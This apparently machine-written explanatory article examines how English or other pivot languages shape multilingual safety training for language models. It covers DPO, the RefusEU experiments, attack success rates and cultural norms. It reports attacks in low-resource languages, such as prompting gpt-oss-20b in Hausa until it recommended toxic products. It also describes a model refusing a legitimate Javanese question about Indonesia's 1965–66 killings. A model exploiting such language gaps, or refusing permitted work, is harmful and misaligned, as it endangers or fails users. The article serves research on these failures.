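# How the Choice of Pivot Language Shapes AI Safety Training for Other Languages

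## Pivot languages and how models learn to refuse

In AI safety training, a pivot language is the language whose data or behaviour serves as the standard for other languages. Researchers also call it an anchor language, and it is usually English. Developers teach a large language model, a program that writes by predicting one piece of text after another, which requests to refuse in English. They then try to extend that behaviour to target languages such as Swahili, Korean or Polish. When a refusal trained in the pivot language also appears in a target language, this is called safety transfer.

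### From predicting text to refusing requests

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It learns to predict each next piece of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. It also learns languages at this stage, but unevenly, because the web has far more English than Swahili. It does not learn what to refuse, so after pretraining alone it may continue a request for a forged document as readily as a request for a recipe.

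Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Some requests are harmful, and for these the good answer is a refusal.

In preference training, each example contains one request and two answers, a "chosen" one that the model should favour and a "rejected" one that it should avoid. If the request is for help forging a land title deed, the chosen answer might be "I can't help with forging a deed. If you have lost yours, the land registry can tell you how to replace it." The rejected answer would explain how to forge the deed.

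Older methods use such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) explains that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, which is simpler and more stable. If p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and q is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it, DPO increases log(p/q) for the chosen answer minus log(p/q) for the rejected one. The comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. This quantity has no term for language. An English pair makes an English refusal more likely, but it makes a Swahili refusal more likely only to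 the extent that the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both languages.

Krasnodębska and colleagues built a set of such pairs, RefusEU, with more than 4,000 for each of twelve European languages. They translated Polish examples and instructions into the other languages, and language models then wrote new harmful requests in each. One of Meta's Llama models wrote the refusals, and a copy of it with the refusal behaviour removed wrote the harmful answers. The fourteen categories of harm came from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. A Lithuanian pair in this set is therefore written in Lithuanian but derived from Polish examples and based on an American company's list of harms, so the language of the data and the source of its norms need separate names.

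### How researchers score refusals

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. A lower ASR means a safer model. The RefusEU test set has 1,400 harmful requests per language, so 14 harmful answers in one language give an ASR of 1%. Two classifier models label each answer, and a third model settles the cases where they disagree.

Automatic labels of this kind are less reliable in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two older open-weight models in ten languages and checked a judge model's labels against human ones. The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English. In the most common kind of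 disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The judge also made the opposite mistake, labelling a Swahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...") as not a refusal.

A model could reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so careful evaluations also count over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are harmless by the standard in use, such as a question about how to *recognise* a forged deed. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, describes an over-refusal test that began as a set of English prompts. Cohere had the set translated into each language, and annotators then refined it and added more natural prompts. The report plots safety against over-refusal and places Command A on the frontier in five of its languages, meaning that no other model compared did better than it on one measure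 without doing worse on the other.

Evaluations also need to measure language consistency, the share of answers that come in the language of the request, because it can be poor even when ASR is excellent. Among the open models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest ASR, never above 2% in any of the twelve languages. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This refusal protects a Latvian speaker who reads no English, but they can't understand it. In the institutes' exercise, 62% of the outputs in one Japanese test were also in English, and several Swahili prompts got replies entirely in English.

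A model can also seem safe only because it understands a language poorly. The Kenyan testers sometimes saw a model misread a Swahili request and repeat it back, which is harmless but is not a refusal. For this reason, Vij and colleagues count an answer as acceptable only if it is both relevant and safe, and they record the refusal rate separately. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that comparisons of ASR across different settings are often invalid. A test set written in English can also bias the result, since its prompts may work better as attacks in English than in translation.

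### Where the anchor language enters

Suppose someone in Mombasa asks a chatbot, in Swahili, how to forge a title deed. A pivot language can influence whether the chatbot refuses through the language of the safety data, through translation before or after the model answers, or through training that makes the model's internal states for different languages more similar.

When the anchor is in the safety data, it has its effect during training, before the user types anything. In the simplest version, developers train the model on English pairs alone and hope that refusal transfers to other languages. The model has then never seen a Swahili refusal, and will produce one only if it treats the Swahili request much as it would the English one. The more thorough version translates the data. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere's research arm did this for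 Aya 101, a model covering 101 languages. A "teacher" model wrote refusals to harmful prompts that other researchers had already published, and the developers machine-translated the set into the 101 languages and fine-tuned Aya on the result. Human experts judged that harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell by 78–89%, though the general quality of the model's output suffered. A model trained this way has seen Swahili refusals and can refuse the Mombasa request in Swahili. But it has seen them only for the harms on the original list, and only where the translation preserved the meaning. Peppin and colleagues note that translated prompts can lose their harmful intent or turn into nonsense.

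*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a method between translating a whole prompt and writing a new one. Its pipeline reduces a harmful prompt to a template, translates the template, and fills the gaps with names and things from the target culture, some harmful and some benign. A template about forging a document could yield a Swahili example about a document that Kenyans use. The pipeline has produced data in 60 languages.

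When translation happens at run time, the pivot language is used during the conversation itself. A translation system turns the Mombasa request into English, and a classifier or the model judges the English version. If the request is refused, the system translates the refusal back into Swahili, or leaves it in English if that step wasn't built. The model needs no Swahili safety data and hardly any Swahili, but the judgment depends on the translation. If the verb for forging is translated as "obtain", the request looks like an innocent question about land registration. This approach can still work well for languages that models handle badly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), cites work on detecting toxic text by Bell and colleagues, who found that translating into English and then classifying beat multilingual classifiers for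 most low-resource languages, those with little digital text or few language tools. Translation can also be used when scoring a model's answers, a step users don't see. Cohere translated Command A's answers into English before judging them only for languages where this gave better results on a development set than judging the untranslated answers.

Training on internal states uses no translator and, in some versions, no example answers in the target language. A model converts each request into long lists of numbers, called activations. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages tend to produce partly similar activations, and training can make them more similar. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that adds a penalty whenever the internal vectors for the same prompt in several languages point in different directions. After such training, the Swahili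 request about the deed should produce activations close to those of its English counterpart and so trigger the same refusal. Other methods skip most of the training. Liang and colleagues locate a small set of weights that carry safety behaviour and compute an edit that moves harmful requests in low-resource languages into the region where that behaviour applies. Shin and Hwang copy whole layers from a model with good safety training in a high-resource language into one that specialises in a low-resource language. All of these methods require a model that can interpret the Swahili sentence, because otherwise there is no useful Swahili representation to move.

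Run-time translation is also easier for an outsider to check, because a log of the translations would show exactly which English sentence the system judged. An English anchor in the training data or the weights leaves no such trace in a conversation, so a user who gets an odd refusal in fluent Swahili cannot tell that the refusal originated in English.

### Why the anchor is usually English

English is the usual pivot language largely because so much safety data already exists in it. A review by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Krasnodębska and colleagues, found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili can translate existing English data within a week or spend months recruiting native speakers to write new data. Other languages can also serve as pivots. Peppin and colleagues describe preference training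 as centred on dominant languages such as English and Chinese, and RefusEU's Polish origins show that a smaller language can be the starting point when a team works in it.

Research follows the same pattern. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied. They found six English-only papers and one other in 2020, and 118 English-only papers and 35 others in 2024. Chinese was the second most studied individual language, with about a tenth as much work as English. Just over half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

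Yong and colleagues call this a widening gap, and in absolute numbers the difference grew from 5 papers to 83. But in the last two years of their survey, work that reached beyond English grew about as fast as the field, so its share hardly changed, from 8 of 34 papers in 2023 to 35 of 153 in 2024. They left out machine-learning conferences and unpublished preprints, though they chose the venues they covered because they expected to find the most linguistic variety there.

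The survey's figures on deployed products are more directly relevant to users. Of the leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, 24 came with a system report. Twenty of these supported a wide range of languages, but only five reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) in more than one language. Companies may have done this work for other models without reporting it, but users of those models could not learn of it from the reports.

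More recent accounts describe much the same situation. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that safety training rarely takes place outside English and, where it does, covers a handful of high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In October, *How I Aligned Your Model* still described safety alignment as heavily focused on English.

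Research on language model safety beyond English has done far more to measure safety than to improve it. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that 86% benchmarked existing models, while 26% proposed ways to make models safer.

The review by Lemofouet and colleagues focuses on the languages with the least data. They narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 and included only papers in English, so they may have missed locally published work. Most of these studies attribute failed transfer to a lack of pretraining data in the language, which leaves the internal features that support refusal weak in that language and gives later safety training little to build on. Words in some languages and scripts are also split into many small fragments, which makes the model's representation of their meaning even less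 clear. African languages are the worst served, with few safety benchmarks and little testing of the newer methods. One case in the review involves gpt-oss-20b, the model with the near-perfect scores in twelve European languages. Inuwa-Dutse prompted it in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, and got it to recommend toxic local products as safe for humans.

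## What it means for a pivot language to carry norms

Suppose a developer trains a model on American English refusals and then extends them to Danish. A Dane who asks how to forge a title deed gets a refusal, and few Danes would mind. An 18-year-old Dane who asks for a cocktail recipe might get a refusal too, because Americans can't legally drink until they are 21. And a parent who asks how to smack a misbehaving child might get advice that many Danes would consider harmful. The argument that pivot languages carry norms in this way has three premises:

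1. Safety transfer takes the model's behaviour in the anchor language as the standard for the target language.
2. That standard includes judgements on which communities reasonably differ.
3. Transfer carries those judgements over along with the ones that nearly everyone shares.

If all three premises hold, whoever chooses the anchor settles these questions for people who were not consulted. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. It borrows the term "portability trap" from Selbst and colleagues to describe the assumption that safety mechanisms built for English will work anywhere, when those mechanisms encode culturally specific norms. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what training does, while the objections to Premises 1 and 2 are partly conceptual.

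### Language and norm source

One objection to premise 1 is that the standard comes from the norm source, which is the policy, list of harms, annotators or labelling model that determined what counts as harmful. A team could write Danish rules in English or American rules in Danish. Similarly, RefusEU applies an American company's list of harms in twelve European languages.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built a test set that shows that several languages can share one source of norms and that one language can have different norms in different countries. They collected 17 regulatory documents on AI, had GPT-5 extract rules from each in its original language, and generated requests that break those rules, with no machine translation at any stage. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish requests are all based on the EU's AI Act. The French requests for France are based on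 the AI Act and two French documents, while those for Canada are based on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

Someone still has to choose whose norms to use for each language. BabelSafe uses Saudi Arabia's norms for Arabic, Brazil's for Portuguese and Spain's for Spanish, so a Moroccan or Mexican using their own language would get another country's norms.

Annotators can apply the same written rule differently. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, gave 1,580 English posts to people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. All the annotators first read the same definition of hate speech. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and the labels from Singapore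 and South Africa differed on 26%.

Much of this is ordinary disagreement between individuals. When Lee and colleagues drew groups of five people at random, regardless of country, two such groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% for the average pair of countries. Nationality therefore made little difference on average, but its effect varied by pair. The disagreement rate between Singapore and South Africa was 7 points higher than between random groups, while the rate between Australia and Britain was lower, at about 16%.

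Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to label the posts. It matched the American labels on 80.6% of them and Singapore's on 74.7%. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not improve the match with Singapore's labels, which was 73.3% with that wording. At least in this older model, the default was closer to American judgements, and naming Singapore was not enough to change it.

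Such defaults matter because models now label much safety data. Five language models, each given the relevant rule, labelled BabelSafe's requests, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the items to which at least four gave the same label. Speakers of each language then labelled a sample, and their labels matched the models' in 81.6% of cases on average. Local conventions also affect what counts as a refusal. In the Farsi tests that Vij and colleagues describe, the evaluator noted that a model can refuse by rejecting a request, withholding advice or doing a slightly different task, and that these forms vary between languages and cultures. This is one person's observation, but it suggests that annotators need separate guidelines for each language.

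The objection is right that English itself sets no standard. If a developer replaces English safety data with a Swahili translation of the same American list, the norms stay the same. But premise 1 still holds if "anchor" means a language together with the source of the norms in its data. Developers usually adopt both at once, because they reuse English datasets with the labels already attached. Methods that pull a model's internal states for Danish towards those for English link the language and its norms even more closely. These methods need no written policy for Danish, so the model's English behaviour becomes the standard, including any unintended quirks.

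### Shared harms and disputed ones

Much of safety training covers harms that nearly everyone recognises, and Premise 2 would matter little if it covered only those. Zhao and colleagues note that most multilingual benchmarks use general risk categories that take no account of language or place. Few people in any country want a chatbot to help with child abuse or weapons, and for such harms copying the anchor protects people. Lucas and colleagues rely on this to answer the charge that universal safety standards are culturally imperialist. They would apply universal standards only to the gravest harms and let the affected communities define local ones, such as caste-based slurs.

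*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives a reason to expect that many harms are shared across languages. The acts that make up grooming and fraud, such as asking a child for secrecy, isolating someone or demanding payment, occur in every language, though in different words. The same words can also be innocent. A stranger might ask a child not to tell their mother about a chat, but so might an older brother who is planning a surprise. The paper suggests that harmful acts carry over between languages better than harmful words do, but it presents this as a hypothesis because the test sets that could check it do not exist yet.

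The study tested whether five open moderation systems could tell harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording as well as a native speaker can. Across eleven languages, the systems fell short in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. One system had its worst results in the same language both for flagging harmless messages and for missing harmful ones. A system can make such errors by misreading the language, even when developers and speakers agree completely about what is harmful. A high rate of needless refusals in Danish would therefore not prove by itself that the model had imported American norms.

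People who agree on a category may also disagree about its boundaries. Hate speech is a familiar category in all five countries that Lee and colleagues studied, yet the countries disagreed on 44% of the posts. Lucas and colleagues describe similar problems with boundaries in safety systems, which may mistake a question about Muslim religious practice for extremism, or a discussion of historical violence in a former colony for hate speech.

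Psychologists disagree about how deep moral differences go. Proponents of "dyadic morality", writing in The Psychologist, argue that harm is the core of a universal moral template, and that people perceive harm even in acts that seem harmless to others. A critic replied in the same publication that disputes about abortion concern matters of principle, such as when a foetus becomes a person, and that rules about spiritual purity are not all about preventing harm. Safety training has to deal with moral disagreement whichever side is right. Two communities that care only about harm can still disagree about whether a foetus can be harmed, and a model asked where to get an abortion must either answer or refuse.

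Premise 2 is therefore true, but probably only for a minority of requests, many of them at the edges of shared categories. Translated test sets can't show how large that minority is, because they contain only what the anchor's developers thought to include.

### Whether moral words have exact equivalents

A developer who wants one policy for every language still has to put it into words, and some linguists doubt that words such as "privacy" mean the same everywhere. The best known of them, Anna Wierzbicka, argues in *Imprisoned in English* (2014) that the social sciences and humanities are stuck in a conceptual framework that comes from English. Her *Współczesne dylematy moralne przez pryzmat dwóch języków* (2006) examines a newspaper debate about moral dilemmas and finds no adequate Polish equivalents for several of its key terms, including "privacy", "fair" and "unreasonable". *Moral sense*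 (2007) makes the same point about its title phrase. British philosophers coined it, and Spanish, German and Chinese have nothing like it, yet scientists who write in English present it as part of human nature.

"Privacy" is the standard example. Tatiana Larina reports in *'Sense of privacy' and 'sense of elbow'* that French, Italian, Polish and Russian all lack a truly comparable word. A dictionary translates the English door sign "Private" into Russian as "Strangers are forbidden to enter". The Russian words for "a private person" suggest someone secretive or unsociable, while the English phrase is neutral.

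The evidence is less clear than such examples make it look. In the 2012 Language Log post *No word for "privacy" in Russian?*, the linguist Barbara Partee went through eleven Russian translations of "privacy" and agreed that none was equivalent. Another linguist, Mark Liberman, added that most claims of the form "language L has no word for X" are weak, because speakers usually have a common phrase for the idea, and he called it silly to think that people without a word for something cannot form the concept. One reader quoted the Russian constitution, which guarantees the "inviolability of private life" and forbids collecting information about it without the person's consent. A rule against publishing someone's medical records would translate into Russian well enough.

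A more serious problem arises when two languages have words that look equivalent but cover different things. *The Grammar of Violence* (Levisen 2018) compares English "violence" with Danish *vold*, its usual translation. Danes tend to regard all physical punishment of children as *vold*, whereas English speakers don't typically think of smacking as violence. Levisen also reproduces Wierzbicka's analysis of Russian *nasilie*. In that analysis, "violence" involves people who hurt others because they feel something very bad. *Nasilie* involves no such feeling, but its victims do not want what is happening and can do nothing about it. A planned, unemotional act of coercion is therefore a central case of *nasilie* but a poor example of "violence". If a developer translates "do not encourage violence" into Danish, the rule may cover a parent's question about smacking, even though nobody decided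 that it should. These analyses describe typical uses, and neither linguist tested how people would label requests to a chatbot.

The evidence is thinner for "harm" and "consent". The entry *en harm (n)* in ConceptNet, a public database of word relations, links "harm" to three French words, *mal* (roughly, pain or evil), *préjudice* (legal damage) and *tort* (wrong). A French policy writer has to choose among them, as translators often do, and can add a definition. The Russian constitution's word for consent, *soglasie*, is also the everyday word for agreement. It leaves open whether reluctant agreement counts, but English speakers argue about that too.

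In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) try to define untranslatability mathematically. They criticise what they call the translation-isomorphism assumption, the idea that every concept in one language has an equivalent in another and that translating there and back preserves its meaning. They represent a concept as a cloud of points, each of which is a multilingual model's encoding of one sentence that uses the word. A faithful mapping from one language's cloud to the other's must send the centre of the first to the centre of the second and preserve which uses are close together. A pair of concepts is unalignable when every possible mapping exceeds the allowed error on at least one of these conditions, ε for the first and δ for the second.

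One of Hsieh and Lian's examples is the Mandarin *xīnkǔ le*. Translating it as "worked hard" keeps its central meaning but loses the distinctions of social rank and indebtedness that its different uses convey. "Violence" and *vold* might be a similar case, where the central meanings match but smacking has a different position relative to the other uses, but Hsieh and Lian did not test this. They expect unalignable concepts to be mainly honorifics, words that manage a conversation, and words whose meaning has changed over centuries. The translation data they cite is also only suggestive. Across 204 languages, language family predicted translation quality, but so did the amount of data available for each language, and the evaluation used ten sentences per language.

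Hsieh and Lian place themselves between the philosopher Quine, who held that translation is indeterminate in general, and Wierzbicka, who is less of a relativist than her examples suggest. In *On folk conceptions of mind* (2006), she counts "good" and "bad" among about sixty concepts that every language can express, and she uses these to define the rest. Policy writers can similarly spell out what a term covers, for instance whether "violence" includes smacking a child. A shared policy is therefore possible despite differences in vocabulary, but someone who knows both languages has to notice where the words diverge, and machine translation leaves that person out.

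### An example with 100 requests

To illustrate the effect of copying an anchor, suppose a model whose anchor is American English receives 100 sensitive requests in Danish. Of these, 60 are harmful by both the American and Danish standards, such as the one about forging a deed. Another 15 are harmful only by the American standard, such as the cocktail recipe, and 10 only by the Danish standard, such as the advice on smacking. The remaining 15, such as a question about recognising a forged deed, are harmful by neither.

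A model that perfectly copies the anchor refuses the 60 requests that are harmful under both sets of labels and the 15 that are harmful only under the anchor's, and answers the other 25. It makes no mistakes by the anchor's labels, and its ASR is 0%, but by Danish labels it answers 10 of 70 harmful requests and refuses 15 of 30 harmless ones.

| Model | ASR, anchor's labels | ASR, Danish labels | Over-refusal, Danish labels |
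|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the anchor | 0% (0 of 75) | 14% (10 of 70) | 50% (15 of 30) |
| Perfect fit to Danish norms | 20% (15 of 75) | 0% (0 of 70) | 0% (0 of 30) |
| Weak transfer | 40% (30 of 75) | 43% (30 of 70) | 17% (5 of 30) |

A developer who tests only against the anchor's labels would prefer the perfect copy to the model that suits Danes exactly, because the second model answers the 15 requests that are harmful only by the anchor's standard. Having Danes relabel a translated test set would solve only part of the problem. They could mark the cocktail recipe as harmless, but they would have no question about smacking to relabel, because the set was translated from the anchor's list of harmful requests.

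The two standards in this example differ on 25 requests in 100, about as often as labels from Singapore and South Africa differed in the study by Lee and colleagues. That study used posts about ethnic, religious and other groups, many chosen for their local references, so a broader mix of requests would probably produce less disagreement. "Danish labels" is also a simplification, since people in the same country disagree. In that study, agreement among annotators from the same country was between 0.34 and 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

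Now suppose transfer is weak. The model refuses only 40 of the 60 shared harms and 5 of the 15 requests that only the anchor's standard forbids, and it answers everything else. It imposes less on Danes than the perfect copy does, because it refuses 10 fewer harmless requests, but it also protects them less, because it answers 20 more harmful ones. In this example, the perfect copy serves Danes better unless they consider a needless refusal more than twice as bad as a harmful answer.

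Real models with weak transfer can also refuse requests that neither standard forbids. Lucas and colleagues describe a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and gets a refusal, while an English speaker asking the same question gets a substantive answer. They attribute the refusal to GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another, and cite a 2024 study for both, so the example needs checking. If the example is accurate, the refusal did not come from the anchor's standard, because the model answered the same question in English.

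The example also shows how to test premise 3. The weak model refuses 67% of requests involving shared harms and 33% of those that only the anchor's standard forbids. If transfer carries both kinds of judgement together, training that raises the first rate should also raise the second. A method that raised only the first would protect Danes from the shared harms without imposing American rules about cocktails on them.

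## Training refusals in one language and testing them in others

Researchers can measure safety transfer directly by training a model to refuse harmful requests in one language and counting its harmful answers in others. Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with RefusEU, their set of refusal examples in twelve European languages. They trained a model on each language alone, so their results can be used to compare English with eleven other anchors. They also trained on mixtures of languages.

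### How the RefusEU experiments worked

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two Llama models, one with 8 billion weights (8B) and one with 70 billion (70B). Other developers had already removed the models' refusals by suppressing the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. The altered 8B model had an average ASR of 59% across the twelve languages, compared with 10% for Meta's original. The altered 70B model averaged 68%, compared with 3% for the original. These high starting rates made the effects of the new training easy to see.

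However, neither model was learning to refuse from scratch. The altered 8B model gave harmful answers to 79% of Polish requests but only 26% of German ones, so some of its earlier tendency to refuse had survived. Both models also kept whatever else they had learned in Meta's safety training. The experiments may therefore show how easily training in one language can restore old refusals, which could be easier than teaching a model to refuse for the first time.

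Krasnodębska and colleagues then applied DPO with four training sets. The balanced set had 2,889 pairs in each of the twelve languages. The high-resource set had only English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The third set had only English, and the fourth had every language except English. The table shows the average ASR over all twelve languages.

| Training data | Number of pairs | ASR, 8B model | ASR, 70B model |
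|---|---|---|---|
| None (Meta's original) | – | 10.25% | 3.01% |
| None (refusals removed) | – | 59.38% | 67.93% |
| Balanced | 34,668 | 3.52% | 0.47% |
| High-resource | 17,334 | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| No English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.01% |

### A balanced mix helped only the larger model

English-only training had the highest ASR of the four on the 70B model and the second lowest on the 8B model. The 70B model's failures were mostly in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have less training text. It answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, but almost none in English. On average it was less safe than Meta's original, so English data alone did not restore the safety lost by removing its refusals.

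The results from Krasnodębska and colleagues support balanced data as the best choice only for the 70B model. On the 8B model, balanced data had the highest ASR of the four. It also did worst on RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic output, where the 8B model's ASR was 2.2% after balanced training and 1.0% after English-only training. The researchers still call balanced data the best choice for both models, and NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, repeats this on its RefusEU project page.

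Even for the 70B model, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of language variety from the effect of more data. The balanced set had twelve times as many pairs as the English one, and every run went through its data three times, so the balanced model also had twelve times as much training. A balanced set of 2,889 pairs, about 240 per language, would have shown whether variety helps when the amount of data stays the same. But quantity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the set without English was nearly as large as the balanced one and still left the 70B model with four times the ASR.

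The differences between the 8B runs are too small to be strong evidence. Krasnodębska and colleagues report one figure per setting, without repeat runs to show how much results vary by chance. Meta's original 8B model also has an ASR in Polish of 2.25% in one of their tables and 13.21% in another. The 1.4-point gap between the best and worst training sets could easily disappear in a second run. The 18-point gap in Slovenian between the English-only and balanced 70B models is much harder to dismiss.

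A low ASR can also hide damage to the model. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave each model 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The 8B model trained without English had the lowest ASR of its group, but its fluency averaged only 1.1 in the six languages with less data. A model that writes broken Latvian gives few harmful answers in Latvian because it gives few usable answers of any kind. The fluency score may be unreliable, though, because the paper prints identical fluency and correctness scores for that run in all six high-resource languages, which looks like a copying error.

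Balanced training made the 70B model the safest, but its average correctness score in the six languages with less data also fell, from 4.2 to 3.3. Its score on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the drop.

### English compared with eleven other anchors

The single-language runs are a fairer comparison of anchors because each used the same number of pairs. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran them only on the 8B model and tested each version in all twelve languages. The following table shows the average result for each training language.

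| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR, all twelve languages | Replies in the user's language, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.5% | 68% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.5% | 50% |
| German | 1.2% | 5.8% | 44% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.1% | 62% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.3% | 63% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 10.8% | 63% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 10.8% | 89% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.2% | 65% |
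| Portuguese | 4.9% | 11.5% | 85% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 15.1% | 44% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 20.8% | 60% |

English was the best training language on this measure, and French came close. For seven of the other eleven languages, training in English worked better than training in the language itself. In Portuguese, for example, the attack success rate was 4.9% after Portuguese training and 0.4% after English training. For German, French, Czech and Slovenian, training in the language itself worked better.

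Latvian was the weakest pivot language. The model trained on Latvian refusals still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests, while the model trained on English refusals gave harmful answers to only 6% of Latvian requests. Every transfer still brought the rate of harmful answers well below the model's initial 59%.

English pairs may have activated the model's existing refusal behaviour more easily because the model had probably seen far more English than Latvian in pretraining, and its original safety training was probably mostly in English too. The anchors might rank differently for a model pretrained mainly on Latvian, so these results don't show that English is a better language for expressing refusals.

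The quality of the training pairs also varied by language. One researcher audited 100 pairs per language after machine-translating them into English. The "chosen" answer was always a safe refusal, but the "rejected" answer, which should have been harmful, was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs, 63 of the Latvian and 57 of the German. DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers, so a harmless "rejected" answer teaches the model less about harm. These differences in quality can't explain the whole ranking, because French was the second-best anchor even though only 63 of its pairs had a dangerous "rejected" answer.

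Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish training left an ASR of only 1.9% in Portuguese, but English training left an even lower one. English was also a better anchor for Polish than Czech was, and a better anchor for Czech than Polish was. Other related pairs did badly. Italian training left an ASR of 12.4% in Spanish, compared with 4.7% after Polish training. Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related, but each was a poor anchor for the other. For a developer choosing one anchor for this model, how well the model knew a language would have been a better guide than how closely that language was related to the others.

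### Refusals in the wrong language

The last column of the table shows that training usually made the model less likely to reply in the user's language, a side effect that ASR does not measure. Meta's original 8B model replied in the user's language almost every time, but after training on most of the sets, it did so only about 70% of the time. The training examples did not teach this directly, since Krasnodębska and colleagues had filtered them so that requests and answers were in the same language. The model trained only on German refusals still replied in German to just 17% of German requests.

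French training left an ASR of only 1.4% in Slovenian, but just 3.4% of the replies were in Slovenian. Italian training kept 89% of replies in the user's language but left an ASR three times as high as French training did. The 8B model may refuse more reliably when it switches from the user's language to one it knows better. If so, training it to stay in Slovenian could weaken its refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that requiring smaller models to reply in the user's language can make them less safe.

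This trade-off isn't inevitable. The 70B model replied in the user's language nearly every time after all four kinds of training, except for some Italian requests after balanced training.

Among finished models, gpt-oss-20b uses a stock English refusal. When users wrote in other languages, fewer than 10% of its replies were in the user's language, and in German only about 1% were. Qwen2.5 14B, a Chinese open model, had a somewhat higher average attack success rate of 3.2%, but the Qwen models replied in the user's language more than 95% of the time. Many speakers of the eleven languages other than English might prefer Qwen for that reason, despite its higher attack success rate.

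### Removing English did not change the definition of harm

The run without English used the same source of norms, so it did not test whether a model can learn to refuse without American norms. Krasnodębska and colleagues based every language's data on the same Polish examples, Llama Guard categories and Llama-written refusals. They kept a request only if both Llama Guard and a second classifier, PolyGuard, labelled it unsafe.

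Llama Guard and PolyGuard also scored the trained models' answers, so the test could measure how well a model had learned this standard in Czech, but not whether Czechs would agree with it. The test resembles those against the anchor's labels in the Danish example, where the perfect copy of the anchor got a perfect score.

Most of the training data also concerned harms that communities tend to agree on. Violent crime, weapons and malicious code each had 350 pairs per language, while hate had 48 and defamation 60. People from different countries often disagree about where hate speech begins, but hate and defamation together made up less than 4% of the training data.

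The experiments also didn't test for over-refusal. Every request in the training data was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so nothing in the data rewarded the model for answering a harmless question. RefusEU is good evidence that refusals of shared harms can move between languages, but it can't show whether needless refusals or disputed judgements move with them, as premise 3 claims.

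### Refusal training that makes models less safe

RefusEU began with models that had lost their refusals. Developers more often want to improve a model that already refuses some requests, and other studies found that this can go wrong.

In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) compared English-only and English–Italian supervised fine-tuning on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably solve the problem, since bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the instructions in the model's prompt worked more consistently.

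In RefusEU, by contrast, English-only training cut the 8B model's ASR in Italian from 64% to 2.9%. The two results are compatible because the models, starting points and training methods differed. Of the training methods, only DPO uses bad answers as well as good ones, but neither study isolates the effect of this.

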